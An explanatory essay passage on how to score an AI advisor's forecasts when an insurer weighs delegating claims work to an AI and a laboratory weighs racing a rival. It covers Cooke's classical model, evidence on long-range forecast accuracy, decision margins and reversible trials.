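An insurer that regretted delegating could hire experienced clerks from its competitors, but there would be few to hire if the competitors had delegated too. If they all used the same advisor, a bias in its advice could also lead them all to make the same mistake at about the same time.

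### Splitting the advice into claims

"Delegate now" combines several claims, which the insurer can score at different times. The advisor's figures here are invented.

| Part of the advice | Advisor's answer | When the insurer can score it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system's error rate in its first six months | 4% | This year |
| The saving in handling costs in the first year | $400,000 | At the end of the year |
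| The clerks' error rate after two years without regular claims | 7% | In two years |
| The time needed to take the work back | Three months | Partly this year, by rehearsing it |
| How many extra mistakes the saving would justify | 100 per 10,000 claims | Never, because this is a value judgment |

A prediction must be worded precisely enough to score later. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* discusses vague wording as one of the difficulties with old predictions. Nobody could score "Staff will keep their skills", even after two years. The insurer could instead ask how many mistakes its clerks will make on 600 past claims whose correct decisions it knows.

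Some predictions behind advice on racing a rival can also be checked much sooner than others. A laboratory can find out this year whether a rival releases a stronger system, but it may take five years to see whether an early lead lasts.

The rival's response is harder to score. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a research proposal, distinguishes "state" forecasts, about what the world will look like, from "impact" forecasts, about what difference an action will make. "The rival will release a system by December" is a state forecast. "The rival will hurry because we did" is an impact forecast, and the laboratory never sees what the rival would have done otherwise. The insurer, by contrast, can estimate impact by keeping some randomly chosen clerks on regular claims and comparing them with the others.

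### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts often need expert estimates of things that nobody can measure in time. In the classical model, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts answer two kinds of questions. Seed questions have answers that the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't. Target questions are the ones the analyst needs answered. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the seed questions were about past changes in food prices, and the target questions were about prices after Brexit.

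For each question, an expert usually gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 seed questions, that is 1, 9, 9 and 1 times on average.

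The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those counts by at least as much through bad luck. For N seed questions, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in range i and pᵢ is the expected share. The analyst then looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is based on the product of the two scores, and the main versions of the model give no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cutoff.

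| Expert | True answers in each range | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 98% |
| Overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.5 | 0.009 | 2% |

The overconfident expert's narrow ranges do little to make up for poor calibration. Overconfidence is common among real experts. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

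This method can detect a shared skew that counterfactual probes miss. If an advisor underestimates every AI system's error rate, too many of the true rates will be above its high values, and its calibration score will fall sharply. But this works only if the advisor's answers to the seed questions are skewed in the same way as its answers to the target questions.

### Whether seed scores carry over

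The best evidence that experts' performance on seed questions, whose answers are already known, predicts their performance on other questions comes from Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They used 33 professional studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. For each study, they calculated the experts' weights from about 80% of the seed questions and tested the weighted panel on the rest, repeating this for every such split. The weighted panel had a better combined score than an equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times.

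The weighted panels' advantage came from narrower ranges. Their information scores were about double those of the equally weighted panels, but their calibration scores were only about three quarters as high. An insurer that mainly wants to avoid unpleasant surprises might reasonably prefer the equally weighted panel.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes earlier tests for judging the method by its own scoring formula and on the same questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke used separate questions but kept the formula. They also cite an analysis that applied a different measure to older studies, in which the weighted panel's middle value was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions come from splitting a few dozen studies in every possible way, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent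 predictions would be.

Other researchers tested the method by leaving out one seed question at a time, with mixed results. Robert Clemen found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could be chance. Cooke objects that leaving out one question is unfair to the weighted panel. In his example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the panel gives tails a 50% chance. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. This objection seems fair and makes the mixed results weaker evidence against weighting.

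The choice of seed questions is a more serious problem. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score because one unusual event affected many of the answers. If all the insurer's seed questions came from a year of severe floods, an expert on ordinary years would score poorly. More questions help, although twenty about the same floods would still be a poor test. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than ten questions.

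All these tests compare seed questions with other seed questions, because the answers to target questions rarely become known. An expert who predicts ordinary food prices well will probably do well on other ordinary prices, but we can be less sure that this expert can predict prices after Brexit.

### Seed questions for an AI advisor

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weighting to a panel of language models taking a difficult multiple-choice exam. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. The seed and target questions came from the same exam, so the result is little evidence of how well a good score on first-year error rates would carry over to questions about staff skills two years later.

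To justify relying on seed scores for long-run advice, a tester would need seed questions that the model hasn't seen answered and that require forecasts as long-range as the advice. Meeting both conditions is hard. *Reading or Remembering?* found that larger modern open models can recall economic outcomes from a date alone. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may know about events after its stated cutoff, and suggest its release date as a safer limit. But if the model was released nine months ago, seed questions that have become answerable since then can test forecasts of nine months at most. To get a two-year record, the tester would need a two-year-old model, which is probably not the one the insurer is using.

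Questions about established facts are a poor substitute for results that come too late. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that leading models had trouble forecasting scientific developments even when given relevant earlier knowledge. They had particular trouble with questions about timing.

The tester can at least ask seed questions about outcomes at several time horizons, such as three, six and nine months, and compare the average signed error at each. If the errors are −1, −2 and −3 points, the insurer should expect a larger error at two years. If they are all close to zero, that is some reassurance, but a skew could still appear at longer horizons.

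### How a skew can appear only at long range

Suppose an advisor correctly estimates a 5% chance that the supplier will withdraw its system in any given year. If the risk is independent from year to year, the chance of a withdrawal within five years is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

An advisor that thinks five years is only slightly riskier than one year might put the five-year risk at 8%. Its signed error would be zero for one year and −15 percentage points for five. It would pass every seed question about the next year, and it would pass the opinion and identity probes if it told everyone 8%. A logical check could catch this mistake, but it could not catch a mistaken belief about how quickly clerks lose their skills.

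Economists have found a skew of this kind in a method for predicting the long-run effects of policies from their short-run results. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) compared the method's estimates with the actual outcomes of nine long-running trials and found them too low on average. People who predict research results tend to err the other way, and *Forecasting Social Science* reports that forecasters overestimated effects on average across 66 projects with known results. An insurer could therefore make a long-run estimate less accurate by correcting it with errors from other kinds of forecasts.

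### Accuracy over longer horizons

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
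|---|---|---|
| Events that happened within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per additional year | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Average direction of error | Too high | Too low |

Accuracy declined in both fields as forecasts extended further into the future, and it declined 2.5 times as fast for borders. Some of this decline comes from the scoring method, since rare events are easier to score well on and fewer events happen in a short period. Only one of the 42 nuclear events happened within five years. A forecaster who knew only how common these events were would have scored about 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at 25.

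Specialists made better forecasts than others about nuclear weapons but not about borders, so a record in one field may be a poor guide to accuracy in another. Tetlock and colleagues warn that their samples were small (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997) and that the participants worked quickly.

A more recent project tested whether people who forecast the short run accurately agree about the long run. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) predicted events over various periods. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Choosing the best short-run forecasters therefore wouldn't have settled the disagreement about those risks, though these results can't show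 who is right.

The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. A laboratory that asked either group about a rival's progress would have received estimates that were too low, despite the forecasters' good records on other subjects.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the questions resolved at the time of its review were mostly short-range. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions,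 so it has an interest in the comparison, but the objection is reasonable.

In tests, AI forecasts are also less accurate when the outcome is further away. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), three models that could search dated articles were right about 62% to 65% of the time early in a question's forecast period and 77% to 80% one day before the answer was known. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, accuracy gradually fell as resolution dates moved from May to August 2025, though only 47 questions resolved in August. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, forecasts were also better closer to the event. Some models beat prediction markets at longer range, but the markets responded faster to late news. None of these tests measures how accurately current models forecast several years ahead.

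### How large an error would reverse the decision

The insurer may not need to know the exact skew. The advisor's estimated error rate is 4% and the clerks' is 6%, so if only mistakes matter, the decision reverses if the advisor's estimate is more than 2 points too low.

Taking the work back reduces this margin. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a year and delegates them for two years. If the advisor is right about the AI, the insurer avoids 200 mistakes a year, or 400 in total. It then takes the work back, and its clerks get 10% of claims wrong for a year while they relearn the job. That adds 400 mistakes, which cancels the benefit.

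The insurer may never need to take the work back. If q is the chance that it does and L is the increase in the clerks' error rate in percentage points, the largest underestimate that delegation can survive is 2 − qL/2 points. (The cost is divided by two because it offsets two years of savings.)

| Chance of taking the work back | Margin if clerks reach 7%, as the advisor expects | Margin if clerks reach 10% |
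|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 25% | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 1.8 points | 1.0 point |
| 100% | 1.5 points | 0 points |

If an advisor underestimates the loss of skill, the insurer will therefore also tolerate too much error in the 4% figure. The two problems are likely to occur together because the insurer is most likely to take the work back if the AI performs badly. If the insurer thinks the cost savings are worth 100 extra mistakes per 10,000 claims, each margin in the table grows by 1 point.

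The laboratory speeds up when the chance of a stronger rival system exceeds 35%, so an estimate of 60% leaves a margin of 25 points. If the rival's response would cancel a third of the benefit of speeding up, the threshold rises to 35% ÷ (2/3) = 52.5% and the margin shrinks to 7.5 points. Two of the three models that Spiro tested overestimated probabilities by more than 7.5 points on average.

### A trial that can be reversed

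Millner and Heyen (2020), in *Prediction*, argue that short-run predictions can partly replace long-run ones when decision-makers can adjust as they go. An article from the American Economic Association gives the contrasting example of a farmer who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather turns bad. An insurer that dismisses its clerks puts itself in the farmer's position. If it keeps them, it can act on the short-run results it can check.

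The insurer could begin by giving the AI 400 randomly chosen claims and having auditors check every decision. It would commit in advance to stopping the trial if the auditors found 25 or more mistakes, just over the clerks' 6% error rate. If the AI's true error rate is 4%, the insurer has about a 2% chance of wrongly stopping the trial. If the true rate is 9%, the chance of stopping is about 98%, and the AI makes about 12 more mistakes than the clerks would have made. If the true rate is 6%, the insurer would stop the trial nearly half the time, but the choice between the AI and the clerks would then matter little.

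The insurer should set the threshold in advance, because managers who have already paid for the system may be tempted to explain away bad results. It should also base the threshold on its own records and values, since an advisor that underestimates the AI's error rate might recommend one that is too lenient.

A short trial can't show how skills change over two years, so the insurer should expand delegation gradually and keep measuring. It could leave a fifth of claims with the clerks, rotate staff through that work, and test the clerks on 600 past claims every quarter. If their error rate reached 8%, the insurer would return more claims to them. Once a year it could have the clerks handle all claims for a week, which would test the advisor's estimate that taking the work back would take only three months.

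Even a trial can start the losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Clerks who expect to be replaced may leave, and the insurer may get no applicants for their jobs. The insurer can reduce this risk by guaranteeing jobs during the trial and continuing to train new clerks. This costs money, and competitors that delegate completely may be able to charge less for a while.

A laboratory has fewer ways to reverse a decision to speed up. It can return to its old pace after three months, but its rival may already have hired more researchers or shortened its safety testing in response. The laboratory could first take steps that don't provoke a response, such as drafting a faster schedule, and decide in advance what evidence about the rival would justify adopting it.
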